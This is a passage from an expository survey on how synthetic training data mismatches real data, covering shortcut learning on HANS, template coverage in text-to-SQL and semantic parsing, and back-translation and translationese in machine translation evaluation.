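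The rules are nested, so the counts for lexical overlap include those for the other two. The 261 pairs that contradict lexical overlap are weak evidence against the rule, because 133 of them have a negation in the first sentence only, and a model can handle those with a second shortcut that links negation to contradiction. *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?* (2020) similarly found that when counterexamples made up about 1% of the training data or less, models switched to new weak features instead of the intended one.

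To test whether models had learned these rules, McCoy and colleagues built a dataset called HANS. It has 30,000 sentence pairs from 30 templates, and following the rules gives the wrong answer on half of them. They trained four models on MultiNLI. All four labeled nearly every HANS pair as entailment, so their accuracy was almost perfect where the rules work and mostly below 10% where the rules fail. BERT scored 84.1% on MultiNLI, but it got every pair wrong when the subject and object swapped places, as in "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor".

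Other research had shown that BERT can tell subjects from objects, so McCoy and colleagues attributed its failure on HANS mostly to the training data. When they added 30,000 HANS-like pairs, which enlarged the training set by about 8%, BERT did very well on HANS. Part of that success may have come from familiarity with the templates. When they left some sentence types out of the added pairs, BERT did well on some of the missing types but scored 0% on passive sentences whose correct label was entailment, probably because many passives in its training data had the opposite label.

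BERT's weakness is easy to reproduce, but its severity varies widely. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that BERT scored 84.6% on MultiNLI and 9.5% on the HANS pairs that have full word overlap but no entailment. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) compared BERT models with similar MultiNLI scores and found scores from 5% to 55% on those pairs. A difference in HANS scores between two single training runs therefore proves little.

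Larger models mostly no longer rely on the simplest rule. In *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (2023), GPT-4 correctly classified at least 92% of the lexical overlap pairs without entailment, but fewer than half of the corresponding subsequence and constituent pairs. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024) uses its own versions of the three tests and reports that GPT-4, with no examples in the prompt, scored 100% on lexical overlap, 73.5% on subsequence and 80% on constituent pairs. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so these figures are not a guide to current models.

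### Ordinary and deliberately biased synthetic data

Zhang and Pavlick used HANS to test whether synthetic data make a model rely more on such a shortcut. They expected a model trained on synthetic MultiNLI-style pairs to score higher on MultiNLI and lower on HANS. They prepared six starting versions of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 with an added classification layer. One had no MultiNLI training, and the other five were trained on 5,000, 10,000, 20,000, 100,000 or 391,722 real pairs.

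Zhang and Pavlick then trained each version further on one of three kinds of data: more real MultiNLI pairs, a random sample of their generator's output, or synthetic pairs chosen so that every entailment pair had full word overlap and no other pair did. Each kind came in sets of 18,020, 36,040 and 73,080 pairs, with the three labels equally common. They tested the resulting models on MultiNLI, all of HANS, and the HANS pairs with lexical overlap but no entailment.

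The ordinary synthetic data did not have the expected effect. It improved the undertrained versions on MultiNLI, and a large enough set matched the improvement from real data. Neither real nor synthetic data helped the well-trained versions much. Only the version that started from 20,000 real pairs clearly improved on MultiNLI while declining on HANS. The version with the full training set also dropped noticeably on HANS, but not steadily as the synthetic set grew, so Zhang and Pavlick call that result inconclusive. In most settings, real data raised HANS scores more, or lowered them less, than synthetic data did. Zhang and Pavlick conclude that a gap exists but may be less serious than they had expected.

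The models trained on the deliberately biased data did worst on almost every test, and their accuracy on the overlap pairs without entailment fell towards zero as training went on.

The make-up of the data explains much of the contrast. The generator made full word overlap more common but barely changed its link to entailment. Of the pairs with full overlap, 91.7% of the synthetic ones and 89.9% of the real ones were labelled entailment. The published rates are enough to estimate what the largest sets contained. The last column of the table shows how much, on average, knowing whether a pair has full overlap reduces the uncertainty about whether it is entailment. That uncertainty starts at 0.918 bits.

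| Set of 73,080 pairs | Pairs with full overlap | Of these, not entailment | Uncertainty removed per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | about 440 | about 45 | 0.006 bits |
| Ordinary synthetic | about 1,030 | about 90 | 0.015 bits |
| Biased synthetic | 24,360 | 0 | 0.918 bits |

In the ordinary synthetic set, overlap is almost useless for predicting the labels as a whole, because nearly 99% of the pairs don't have it. The set also contains about twice as many counterexamples as a real set of the same size. In the biased set, a model can identify every entailment pair from overlap alone. The worked example, where the pattern appears in 92% of the training data and its agreement with the label rises by 17 points, is much closer to the biased set. The ordinary set was therefore barely a test of the mechanism in that example.

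### How strong a pattern must be

Zhang and Pavlick's two kinds of synthetic data differ widely, so the threshold could lie anywhere between them. In their biased set, overlap also rose from 1.4% of the pairs to a third, and its agreement with entailment rose from 91.7% to 100%. Because both changed at once, the experiment doesn't show which one caused the damage or whether both were needed.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, varied agreement in smaller steps but used a different kind of training, reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct final answers. They trained on 500 factual questions suited to web search and 500 mathematics problems suited to running code. Some questions ended with an irrelevant instruction about how to format the answer. The researchers varied how often this instruction came with a search question, then added it to new mathematics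 problems and counted the extra, unnecessary searches.

| Share of training questions with the instruction that were search questions | Rise in searches on mathematics problems |
|---|---|
| 100% | 21.7 points |
| 90% | 12.1 points |
| 80% | 11.7 points |
| 70% | 0.0 points |
| 60% | 1.4 points |
| 50% | 2.1 points |

The apparently sharp break between 70% and 80% is based on a single training run per row, and Yang and colleagues leave open whether the threshold holds for other cues or larger training runs. Their other results suggest that it would change. When they attached cues associated with programming to the search questions, the rise was at most 3.5 points even at 100% agreement. Cues attached to the mathematics problems had little effect in any version, and the model also made little progress on those problems. A model may come to rely on a pattern only when the pattern accompanies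 something the model is successfully learning.

Agreement above 80% does not always produce a collapse, because word overlap exceeded that level of agreement in the ordinary synthetic pairs without producing one. A pattern also doesn't have to be common for a model to rely on it. Full overlap occurs in only 0.6% of MultiNLI, yet BERT behaved as if it had learned from that data the rule that overlap means entailment. This may be because pairs that share most of their words are also more often entailment, which would give the model far more evidence for the rule than full overlaps alone. Zhang and Pavlick counted only full overlaps, so their figures don't show whether their generator strengthened the partial-overlap pattern.

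Template generators can easily produce a pattern as strong as the one in the biased set. For instance, whenever a template mentioned a column, SyntaxSQLNet's script wrote the same column name into the question and the query. A language model that writes freely is less likely to be so regular. So Zhang and Pavlick's mostly negative result is better evidence about fine-tuned generators like theirs than about templates or about prompts that ask for a particular style.

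Even for fine-tuned generators, the evidence comes from one task, one model family and one already known shortcut. A generator might leave word overlap unchanged but strengthen a pattern that HANS doesn't test, such as the link between syntactic templates and subject areas that Shaib and colleagues studied. Training order may also matter. Zhang and Pavlick trained on real data first and synthetic data afterwards, while many developers mix the two in a single run, where real exceptions keep appearing alongside the synthetic examples. Zhang and Pavlick also point out that larger generators, with more world knowledge, might correct some of a corpus's biases instead of copying them.

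## Test questions with familiar and unfamiliar patterns

Semantic parsing, the task of turning a sentence into a formal query, allows a more general test than word overlap, which is one known pattern in one task. Every question comes with a correct query, so researchers can remove the names from the query, check whether the remaining structure occurs in the training data, and score questions with familiar and unfamiliar structures separately. Text-to-SQL is one kind of semantic parsing, and other kinds use logical forms, expressions of meaning that a program can run against a database.

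Wang, Berant and Liang introduced the Overnight procedure in 2015 for developers who need a parser in a new domain but have no data. A grammar generates logical forms, each with a stock sentence such as "lake that has the largest area". Crowdworkers rewrite each stock sentence in ordinary English, for example as "Find me the largest lake", and the parser trains on the rewritten questions. The grammar has general rules for operations such as comparison and negation, plus a list of phrases for the domain, such as "publication year". It generates every meaningful combination up to a chosen depth of nesting.

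The original Overnight dataset has 13,682 examples in eight domains, according to *Constrained Language Models Yield Few-Shot Semantic Parsers* (2021). Each logical form has one stock sentence and about eight human rewrites, which express an idea like "larger" in more ways than the grammar allows, as *Unsupervised Dual Paraphrasing for Two-stage Semantic Parsing* (2020) points out.

### Separating meaning from phrasing

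Parsers trained on Overnight data do much worse on real questions. Herzig and Berant (2019), in *Don't paraphrase, detect! Rapid and Effective Data Collection for Semantic Parsing*, looked for the reasons by splitting the data into two factors. If x is a question and z is its logical form, then

p(x, z) = p(z) p(x | z)

Here p(z) is how often each meaning occurs, and p(x | z) is how people phrase a given meaning. In Overnight data, the grammar determines p(z), and crowdworkers looking at a stock sentence determine p(x | z). Either distribution can differ from real use, and a difference in p(x | z) is a language mismatch.

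Herzig and Berant repeated the procedure for GeoQuery and Scholar and compared the generated examples with the real ones. The operations they contain occur at very different rates:

| Operation | GeoQuery, real | GeoQuery, generated | Scholar, real | Scholar, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation ("state with no rivers") | 1% | 55% | 1% | 57% |
| Two conditions joined | 19% | 80% | 42% | 78% |
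| Largest or latest | 27% | 14% | 18% | 8% |
| Counting | 10% | 2% | 16% | 2% |

The grammar has no information about what people want to know, so it can produce valid but useless requests, such as one for the sum of the publication years of all papers on semantic parsing. Herzig and Berant judged 31 of 100 generated GeoQuery examples unlikely to occur in real use.

### Coverage and the overall score

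They found that missing structures were a more serious problem than wrong frequencies. To measure this, they replaced the names in each logical form with their types to get a template. Coverage is the share of real questions whose template also occurs in the generated data.

| Grammar depth | GeoQuery, examples generated | GeoQuery, coverage | Scholar, examples generated | Scholar, coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
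| 4 | 166 | 51.7% | 91 | 17.4% |
| 5 | 4,480 | 76.5% | 2,283 | 63.7% |
| 6 | 249,617 | 89.4% | 91,739 | 90.9% |
| 7 | 2,086,830 | 94.1% | 655,516 | 95.2% |

Depth 5 is about the practical limit because someone has to rewrite every generated example. At the 6 cents per rewrite that Herzig and Berant paid, depth 6 would cost about $15,000 for GeoQuery alone and add 13 points of coverage.

A parser trained on the depth-5 data answered 78.7% of GeoQuery questions correctly when their template was covered and 10.7% when it was not. For Scholar the figures were 65.6% and 5.2%. With coverage c, the overall score is a weighted average of the two accuracies:

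A = c × A_covered + (1 − c) × A_uncovered

- GeoQuery: 0.765 × 78.7 + 0.235 × 10.7 = 62.7
- Scholar: 0.637 × 65.6 + 0.363 × 5.2 = 43.7

The scores on the separate test sets were 61.9% and 40.8%, so the formula comes close. On held-out examples from the generated data, the same parsers scored above 80%.

If the GeoQuery parser were tested on an outside corpus with only 40% coverage, and its accuracy on each kind of question stayed the same, its score would drop from 62.7% to 37.9%. This could happen even if the new users' phrasing were no harder. Each point of lost coverage lowers the score by 0.68 points.

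Gains also shrink as coverage falls. If extra synthetic data raises accuracy on covered templates by 10 points and has no effect on the others, the overall gain is 7.7 points at 76.5% coverage but 4 points at 40%. The gap between scores on the two corpora widens even though both scores have risen and the model has learned no shortcut.

The uncovered templates are largely those that need a deeper grammar, so they are probably harder as well as unfamiliar. The 68-point difference between covered and uncovered questions on GeoQuery therefore overstates the effect of unfamiliarity by an unknown amount.

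### The cost of phrasing alone

Crowdworkers' rewrites can follow the stock sentence closely. They rewrote "river that traverses california and that has the largest length" as "What river that traverses California has the largest length?" The real question was "What is the longest river in California?"

To isolate the language mismatch, Herzig and Berant kept the real logical forms, so that their distribution, p(z), was exactly right, and changed only the questions. Twelve graduate students in language processing rewrote the stock sentences, with instructions to make the new wording significantly different.

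The researchers trained parsers on the real and the rewritten questions, using two kinds of word representation. GloVe gives each word one fixed vector, while ELMo adjusts the vector to the sentence.

| Representation | Training questions | GeoQuery | Scholar |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo | Real | 86.3 | 83.4 |
| ELMo | Rewritten | 77.7 | 73.5 |
| GloVe | Real | 84.9 | 78.2 |
| GloVe | Rewritten | 71.6 | 67.2 |

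Differences in phrasing alone lowered scores by 8.6 points on GeoQuery and 9.9 on Scholar with ELMo, and by 13.3 and 11.0 with GloVe. Better pretraining evidently makes up for part of a language mismatch, but a large part remained in this experiment.

The full gap between Overnight data and real data was 24.4 points on GeoQuery and 42.6 on Scholar. Subtracting the loss from phrasing leaves 15.8 and 32.7 points as a rough estimate of the loss from the wrong mix of meanings. This estimate is slightly too high, because ordinary crowdworkers wrote the Overnight questions and probably stayed closer to the stock sentences than the students did.

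### Question splits and query splits

Choosing the unfamiliar structures at random would make the test fairer, because they would not be systematically harder. Finegan-Dollak, Kummerfeld and colleagues had already built such a test in *Improving Text-to-SQL Evaluation Methodology* (2018). They observed that the usual question split treats each question-query pair as a separate item. A question about the states bordering Texas can go into the training set and one about the states bordering Massachusetts into the test set, although their queries differ only in a name. A query split puts all questions whose queries are identical apart from such names on the same side, so every test question needs a query structure that is absent from the training set.

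They also built a baseline that cannot produce a new query. It picks a query template from the training set and fills its slots with words from the question. It must therefore score zero on a query split, but it was competitive with the neural parsers of the time on question splits. The table compares it with a sequence-to-sequence parser that can copy words from the question.

| Dataset | Questions per distinct query | Template baseline, question split | Neural parser, question split | Neural parser, query split |
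|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advising (university courses) | 21.7 | 80 | 70 | 0 |
| Restaurants | 16.4 | 95 | 100 | 4 |
| ATIS (flights) | 5.6 | 46 | 51 | 32 |
| Scholar | 4.2 | 52 | 59 | 5 |
| GeoQuery | 3.6 | 57 | 71 | 20 |
| Academic | 1.1 | 0 | 81 | 74 |

If the baseline always chose the right template and filled every slot correctly, it would score 69% on ATIS, 78% on GeoQuery, 84% on Scholar and 100% on Advising and Restaurants. These maximum scores are in effect the share of test questions in each question split whose templates appear in training. If the neural parser gets 20% of questions with unfamiliar GeoQuery templates right, as it did on the query split, its 71% on the question split implies about 85% on questions with familiar ones. This estimate is rough because the two splits have different training sets. But it is close to the contrast that Herzig and Berant found, and here the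 unfamiliar templates were selected at random. It is therefore unlikely that most of their result is explained by unfamiliar templates being harder.

On Advising's query split, the parser answered 675 of 705 questions with a known query that belonged to a different question. On ATIS, it did this for only 68 of 347 questions. It more often assembled a new query from familiar parts, and that query was sometimes correct.

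Academic is the exception in the table. Its questions all begin "return me" and add conditions in a regular way, which Finegan-Dollak and colleagues suspect makes new combinations easy. Its low redundancy alone does not explain the result, since parsers did badly on the query splits of two other low-redundancy datasets. When the researchers reduced four query splits to one question per query, accuracy stayed the same or fell.

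The effect also depends on what counts as the same query. The choice of split made little difference when Finegan-Dollak and colleagues used logical forms instead of SQL for ATIS and GeoQuery. Those logical forms follow the question's wording more closely, so two paraphrases with the same SQL query can have different logical forms. *Confidence Estimation for Error Detection in Text-to-SQL Systems* (2025) counts more queries as the same by also masking table and column names, so queries with the same structure but different columns cannot fall on both sides of the split.

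Spider uses different databases for training and testing, which *Recent Advances in Text-to-SQL* (2022) calls a database split, but the same query structures can still appear in both.

### Labelling real questions instead of writing new ones

Herzig and Berant's remedy, GRANNO, starts from unlabeled real questions, which a developer can get from query logs or from people trying a prototype. The grammar generates about 350,000 stock sentences, up to depth 6. For each real question, a similarity model picks the five closest stock sentences, and a crowdworker chooses the one with the same meaning or rejects them all. The chosen sentence's logical form becomes the question's label. The similarity model then trains on these choices and picks new candidates for the questions still unlabeled, and the process repeats until a round adds no new labels.

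Nobody writes paraphrases, so the phrasing comes from real users, and the mix of meanings is also close to real use. Depth 6 is practical because workers look only at candidates for real questions. The procedure labelled 89% of the original training questions.

| Training data | GeoQuery | Scholar | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight | 61.9 | 40.8 | 51.3 |
| GRANNO | 72.0 | 69.2 | 70.6 |
| Real questions with expert labels | 86.3 | 83.4 | 84.9 |

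GRANNO cost $155 for 2,594 judgements, against $515 for 7,140 Overnight paraphrases. With simulated workers who never made a mistake, the average rose to 75.8%, so labelling errors account for roughly a third of the remaining gap. The method also depends on the quality of its initial similarity measure, which put the right sentence among its top five for only about half of the questions and could do worse in another domain. Developers who have no users yet cannot use GRANNO.

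### Whether the gap persists in newer models

A recent system shows much the same pattern as Overnight. In *GLARE*, Vasu and Mangannavar (2026) fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on 50,000 synthetic pairs from 24 query templates for a system that answers questions about how an image classifier makes its decisions.

| Test questions | Correct |
|---|---|
| New questions from the training templates | 95.2% |
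| The same kinds of question about another set of objects | 89.6% |
| Familiar query types in unfamiliar phrasing | 45.1% |
| SQL constructs absent from training | 19.5% |

Accuracy fell on questions with new phrasing or new structures but hardly changed on those with new names. The model correctly answered only 12% of informally worded questions, such as those starting "yo how many". When a question needed an unfamiliar construct, the model tended to write the closest familiar query, which ran without an error but returned the wrong result. A 27-billion-parameter version did no better on the last two rows combined (34.3% against 35.0%). The researchers designed these questions to be awkward, so real users would probably see a smaller drop.

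*Know Your Context Bank* (Li, Pourreza and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence because its researchers, at Google, controlled for difficulty. A context bank is a collection of approved questions and queries that a text-to-SQL system can look up or train on. The researchers broke each query into separate decisions, such as a filter or a join, and generated 1,097 test questions that varied in how many of these decisions they shared with a bank of 1,501 entries. They selected the questions so that those sharing many decisions and those sharing few were equally hard for a system without the bank. The bank's benefit fell step by step as questions shared less with it, and had largely disappeared once about three quarters of a question's logic was new, whether the system looked up examples or trained on them. Training hard enough to reproduce the bank could also lower accuracy on databases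 outside it.

Coverage of query types matters even within a single human-written dataset. In *COAL-SQL*, Cai, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained models on two sets of 3,000 BIRD examples, one random and one without queries that count, sum or average. The second set gave worse results with both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, especially on questions that needed the missing operations.

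A small set of templates might be enough for most users. *Are LLMs Overkill for Databases?* (2026) reports that 13% of the templates accounted for 90% of a sample of more than 20,000 queries. But the researchers generated those questions and queries from database designs, so some of the concentration may come from their generator rather than from what people ask.

Fine-tuning on data with the wrong structures can make a model worse. Rafiei, Heisler and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Align with My Task?*, found that BIRD's training set contains 32% of the distinct query templates in its development set, but only 2% of those in Gretel, a synthetic text-to-SQL dataset. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on BIRD and examined the Gretel questions that it had answered correctly before but now got wrong. On these questions, the number of its queries that list a total beside another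 column, such as each region with its sales, fell from 129 to 13, while the number that return only a total rose from 63 to 209. BIRD's training data has a similar imbalance, with 1,168 queries that return only a total and 35 that list one beside another column.

Stronger pretraining seems to protect against this. For CodeLlama and Qwen2, Rafiei and colleagues could partly predict the benefit of fine-tuning from how well the training queries matched the target's structure, with correlations of 0.62 and 0.54. For the newer Qwen2.5-Coder models, the correlation was 0.03, and fine-tuning changed accuracy by less than 1% whichever dataset they used. Other synthetic data have had larger effects on Qwen2.5-Coder models. Sterbentz and colleagues compared five synthetic datasets on six benchmarks. Three lowered the average score of Llama models but raised that of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder.

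Phrasing can affect accuracy even without fine-tuning. Safarzadeh, Oroojlooyjadid and Roth (2025), in *Evaluating NL2SQL via SQL2NL*, had language models write ten new questions for each of 1,000 correct Spider queries, then answer them. Accuracy fell from 79.5% to 69.2% for the largest Llama 3.1 model and from 62.9% to 42.5% for the smallest. The drops on BIRD were much smaller. Some of the Spider drop is probably an artefact, because the new questions can leave out information. For example, a request for each continent's ID, name and number of countries became a request for "the distribution of countries across different continents", which doesn't specify what to return.

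In *SPENCE*, Safarzadeh, Patel and colleagues (2026) ranked the rewrites by how far their grammatical structure departed from the original. On Spider, all six models lost more than 10 to 15 points on the most distant rewrites, while on BIRD they lost almost nothing. Differences in length did not explain the trend, and it persisted among rewrites with similar word overlap. When a different model wrote the questions, the three systems tested still lost 6 to 8 points. Human raters checked 100 Spider examples and judged over 85% of the rewrites equivalent to the original, with no systematic difference between near and distant ones. Faulty rewrites may therefore explain part of the loss, but they do not easily explain why it grew with distance.

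The researchers read the result as a sign that models have seen Spider, released in 2018, more often than BIRD, released in 2023. They acknowledge that the two also differ in difficulty and annotation style. Without access to the training data, they cannot tell from this test whether the models memorised Spider's questions or rely on its style of phrasing. The models in both rewriting experiments date from 2024 and 2025, so scores may fall less for the strongest current models.

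## Machine translation: a gain and a loss in one test set

For years, the standard test sets for machine translation mixed two kinds of text, and a common type of synthetic data resembled only one of them. Adding that data could raise the score on the half it resembled and lower it on the other half, while the overall score still rose.

### Back-translation and forward translation

Translation systems learn from parallel data, which are sentences paired with human translations. These pairs are scarce compared with ordinary text in a single language, so developers use translation models to make more. For a French-to-English system, back-translation starts from English text:

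1. Train an English-to-French model on the real pairs.
2. Use it to translate a large collection of English text into French.
3. Pair each machine-made French sentence with the English sentence it came from.
4. Train the French-to-English model on the real and synthetic pairs together.

In forward translation, the developer trains a French-to-English model on the real pairs, uses it to translate French text into English, and adds the results to the training data for a new French-to-English model.

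In back-translation, the machine's errors are in the French input, and the model still learns to produce English that a person wrote. Forward translation pairs genuine French with machine-made English, so the model learns to produce the machine's mistakes as well.

Translated text has a distinctive style, called translationese. *The Effect of Translationese in Machine Translation Test Sets* (Zhang and Toral, 2019) describes it as simpler, more standardised and more explicit than original writing, with traces of the source language. Machine translations have some of the same features, and *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work that found these features even after human editing. Back-translated French should therefore look more like a person's translation from English than like a journalist's original French.

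### Test sets with two halves

WMT, an annual machine translation competition, used to build each news test set from text originally written in both languages. Zhang and Toral give the Chinese-English set from 2017 as an example. It had 1,000 sentences written in Chinese and translated into English, and 1,001 written in English and translated into Chinese. The organisers could use the same set to test both directions, which halved the cost.

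As a result, about half the input for a Chinese-to-English system was already a translation from English, and the English original was its reference translation. Marie, Rubino and Fujita (2020) point out in *Tagged Back-translation Revisited* that users rarely need to translate such text back into English.

Translated input is also easier to translate. Zhang and Toral examined human ratings of the best system in each of 17 translation directions between 2016 and 2018, and found higher ratings for translated input in almost every case. The best English-to-Turkish system in 2017 scored 40.0 out of 100 on sentences written in English and 65.2 on sentences translated into English. The two halves of the test set contain different sentences, so isolating the effect of synthetic data requires the four-cell comparison, with one half in each column.

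### French to English by original language

Bogoychev and Sennrich (2019) made this comparison for French to English in *Domain, Translationese and Noise in Synthetic Data for Neural Machine Translation*. They had 35.8 million real sentence pairs, and made synthetic pairs by back-translating 49.8 million English news sentences and forward-translating 46.1 million French ones. They generated these translations with both a transformer, the standard architecture today, and an older recurrent network. The final systems were all transformers with the same settings.

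They scored the systems with BLEU, which measures on a scale from 0 to 100 how many short word sequences a translation shares with a reference translation. These are the results on newstest2011, WMT's 2011 news test set, with back-translations from the transformer:

| Training data | Originally French | Translated into French | Whole set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real pairs only | 32.3 | 45.3 | 38.8 |
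| Real pairs plus back-translation | 30.3 | 50.8 | 40.7 |
| Change | −2.0 | +5.5 | +1.9 |

The whole test set excludes sentences first written in a third language. The translated half stands for the imitated corpus and the original half for the outside corpus. G_in is +5.5 and G_out is −2.0, so the gap between the scores on the two halves grows by 7.5 points.

BLEU pools its counts over a whole test set, so the total is not exactly an average of the two halves, but here it comes close. If a share s of the text is originally French, the change in the total is roughly

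−2.0s + 5.5(1 − s) = 5.5 − 7.5s

If the two halves are equal in size, this gives +1.75; the measured change was +1.9. The change would be zero if about 73% of the test set were originally written in French. Someone who translates only news written in French would see a two-point drop, even though the published total rose with back-translation.

The same thing happened in all six test sets from 2008 to 2013. Back-translation from the transformer lowered the score on original French by 1.4 to 3.3 points, raised it on translated French by 2.5 to 5.5, and raised the total by 0.3 to 1.9. Forward translation with the recurrent network raised the score on original French by 0.7 points on average and lowered it on translated French by 1.6, and the total fell slightly every year. A developer who looked only at the total would have discarded forward translation, even though it had the higher BLEU score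 on original French.

### Whether translated input explains the difference

An obvious explanation is that training on machine-made French had made the model better at handling translated French as input and worse at handling natural French. Edunov, Ott and colleagues (2019), in *On The Evaluation of Machine Translation Systems Trained With Back-Translation*, tested this for German and Russian, each to and from English, and found the same split. Back-translation added between 5.7 and 10.1 BLEU on the translated halves and changed scores on the original halves by between −2.6 and +0.6.

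Professional translators then made a second version of the original sentences. A sentence written in German already had a human English translation, which served as the reference, and the translators turned this English back into German. The systems could then translate either the natural or the translated German, with the same meaning and the same reference. If back-translation had adapted a system to translated input, that system should benefit more than other systems from the switch to translated German.

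| Change in BLEU with translated input | English→German | German→English | English→Russian | Russian→English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without back-translation | +6.0 | +6.6 | +11.5 | +6.1 |
| Trained with back-translation | +6.9 | +7.0 | +12.1 | +6.4 |

The systems with back-translation benefited more from translated input, but only by about half a point on average. Back-translation's effect was an average of 9.3 points higher on the translated halves than on the original halves, so translated input accounts for only about 6% of that difference.

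The references also differ between the two halves. They are original target-language text when the input is a translation, and translations when the input is original. Edunov and colleagues collected translated references for the halves with translated input as well, so they could score the same outputs against both kinds. Against the original target-language text, the systems with back-translation were ahead by an average of 8.0 BLEU. Against the translated references, they were behind by an average of 1.2, though the difference ranged from −5.7 to +2.3 across the four directions. On the halves with original input, they were behind by 1.3.

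So nearly all of the average split between the two halves of the test set in these experiments depends on the reference. Back-translation trains a system on large amounts of text that people wrote in the target language, which makes its output more like that text. This raises BLEU only when the reference is also natural text. The synthetic data still match one half of the test set better than the other, mainly in the sentences the model learns to produce.

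### What human raters preferred

Edunov and colleagues also had professional translators rate the outputs against the source sentences. The translators preferred the systems with back-translation in all four directions and on both halves. The average improvement was 0.20 standard deviations on original text, where BLEU showed no gain, and 0.09 on translated text. Native speakers who compared outputs without seeing the source also found those from the back-translation systems more fluent, by 50 votes to 33 for English to German and 37 to 21 for English to Russian.

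Bogoychev and Sennrich recruited four native English speakers to rate French-to-English translations of 1,008 sentences on a scale from 1 to 5. Adequacy is how well a translation conveys the meaning of the original.

| Training data | Adequacy, original French | Adequacy, translated French | Fluency, original French | Fluency, translated French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real pairs only | 4.18 | 4.05 | 3.87 | 3.96 |
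| Plus back-translation | 4.15 | 4.14 | 4.05 | 4.10 |
| Plus forward translation | 4.10 | 3.98 | 3.60 | 3.70 |

On original French, the differences in adequacy are small enough to be chance, but back-translation has a clear advantage in fluency. Forward translation got the lowest ratings, even though it had mostly done best there by BLEU.

These ratings have two weaknesses. The raters often disagreed, with agreement scores of 0.16 for fluency and 0.26 for adequacy, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They also rated the system whose back-translations came from the recurrent network, and its score on the original half of newstest2011 fell by only 0.8 points, compared with 2.0 for the transformer version.

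### Style, subject matter and the metric

Subject matter may also contribute to the split. French newspapers cover events such as local elections in Quebec, while the English news in these test sets is mostly about American or international topics. Back-translated English news therefore gives a system more training data on the subjects of the translated half.

Bogoychev and Sennrich tried to separate the effects of subject and style by training two language models, one on English news and the other on French news machine-translated into English. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. On English news in its original form, the first model did much better (101.9 against 118.7). They then tested both models on English news that people had translated into French and a machine had translated back into English, so that it kept the subjects of English news but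 had the style of a translation. On this text the two models were almost level, at 98.0 and 99.7. Subject and style both seem to affect perplexity, and here their effects roughly cancelled out.

For the French-to-English systems, the evidence for a loss of quality is weak. BLEU fell on original French, but adequacy hardly changed and fluency improved, and Edunov and colleagues showed experimentally how translated references can produce this result. A small loss of accuracy remains possible, particularly in the transformer version, which nobody rated. The gain on translated French was probably real but inflated, since in their experiments a large rise in BLEU on that half came with only a small rise in human ratings.

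### Tagging the synthetic sentences

The evidence of harm is stronger when a system trains on back-translations with no way to tell them apart from real data. As a remedy, *Tagged Back-Translation* (Caswell, Chelba and Grangier, 2019) proposed adding a marker to the start of every synthetic source sentence during training and leaving real sentences unmarked. Test inputs are also unmarked, so the model treats them like real data.

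Other researchers had found that back-translation works better when words in the synthetic sentences are dropped and shuffled. They thought the noise helped by adding variety. Caswell and colleagues argued that it instead showed the model which sentences were synthetic. When they added the same noise to the real sentences, so that it no longer distinguished the two, English-to-German scores averaged 32.1 BLEU. Tagging the synthetic sentences then raised the average to 33.5.

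These are their average scores without added noise:

| Training data | English→French | English→German | English→Romanian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real pairs only | 32.8 | 32.1 | 28.3 |
| Plus back-translation | 29.2 | 33.1 | 32.6 |
| Plus tagged back-translation | 34.1 | 34.8 | 33.0 |

The English-to-French results come from a single training run each, and Caswell and colleagues suspected that their setup for that pair was not ideal.

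The English-to-German model trained with untagged back-translations tended to translate almost word by word, and the tagged model didn't. Adding the tag to real test sentences lowered the tagged model's score by 2.9 BLEU. It also raised the share of output words that appeared in the source from 8.9% to 10.7%, close to the 11.4% in the back-translated data. The model had evidently learned the patterns of the synthetic data but reproduced them mostly when the tag was present. The choice of reference cannot explain this change in behaviour.

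Marie and colleagues trained systems with 25 million back-translated sentences, either tagged or untagged, and scored them separately by the original language of the test text. The table gives the average change in BLEU over seven to nine test sets, relative to training on real pairs only. Their translated text includes some originally written in a third language.

| Direction | Original text, untagged | Original text, tagged | Translated text, untagged | Translated text, tagged |
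|---|---|---|---|---|
| German→English | −1.5 | +0.2 | +4.0 | +3.1 |
| English→German | −3.9 | +0.6 | +0.9 | +2.4 |
| French→English | −4.6 | −0.4 | +0.7 | +1.0 |
| English→French | −6.5 | +0.9 | +3.1 | +1.6 |

Tagging removed nearly all of the loss on original text and kept a gain on translated text. The largest loss was on original English in the 2014 English-to-French test, where the score fell from 38.2 to 26.1 without tags but rose to 39.7 with them.

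Translated references alone are unlikely to explain a 12-point drop, since the largest drop against such references in Edunov and colleagues' experiments was 5.7 points. The way the synthetic text was generated may be part of the reason. Marie and colleagues used beam search, which looks for the most probable translation, while Bogoychev and Sennrich sampled words at random according to their probabilities. Sampling adds noise that may work as a weak tag.

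But Marie and colleagues relied on BLEU. A tagged model might avoid the drop partly by reserving its most natural style for tagged input, which would bring its output for untagged input closer to the translated references. Human ratings of tagged and untagged systems on original text would show how much quality the untagged systems lose.

The loss also depends on how much real data a system has. When Marie and colleagues used only 200,000 real pairs and a million back-translated ones, back-translation improved the scores on both kinds of text in every test, and tagging made little difference. A weak system apparently gains so much from extra target-language text that the faults of the synthetic input matter less.

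Even with tags, systems trained on up to 150 million back-translated sentences scored lower than systems that used fewer, though tagging prevented a larger drop. Caswell and colleagues found that tagging did not help with forward translation, where the model learns to produce the machine-made text.

### Later test sets and large language models

WMT's *translation task* (2019) stopped using the same test set in both directions for English paired with Chinese, Czech, German, Finnish and Russian. Each direction got its own set, containing only documents originally written in the source language. Pairs new that year, such as English and Gujarati, still used one set for both directions, with half the documents originally written in each language.

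This made the input realistic, but it also made every reference a translation, so BLEU could miss a real improvement in fluency. According to Edunov and colleagues, a system that relied on large-scale back-translation ranked eighth by BLEU in 2019 but first in the human evaluation. They recommend adding a language model's fluency score when human ratings are not available. The competition has since moved beyond news, and WMT (2026) covers a range of domains, genres and modalities, with human evaluation.

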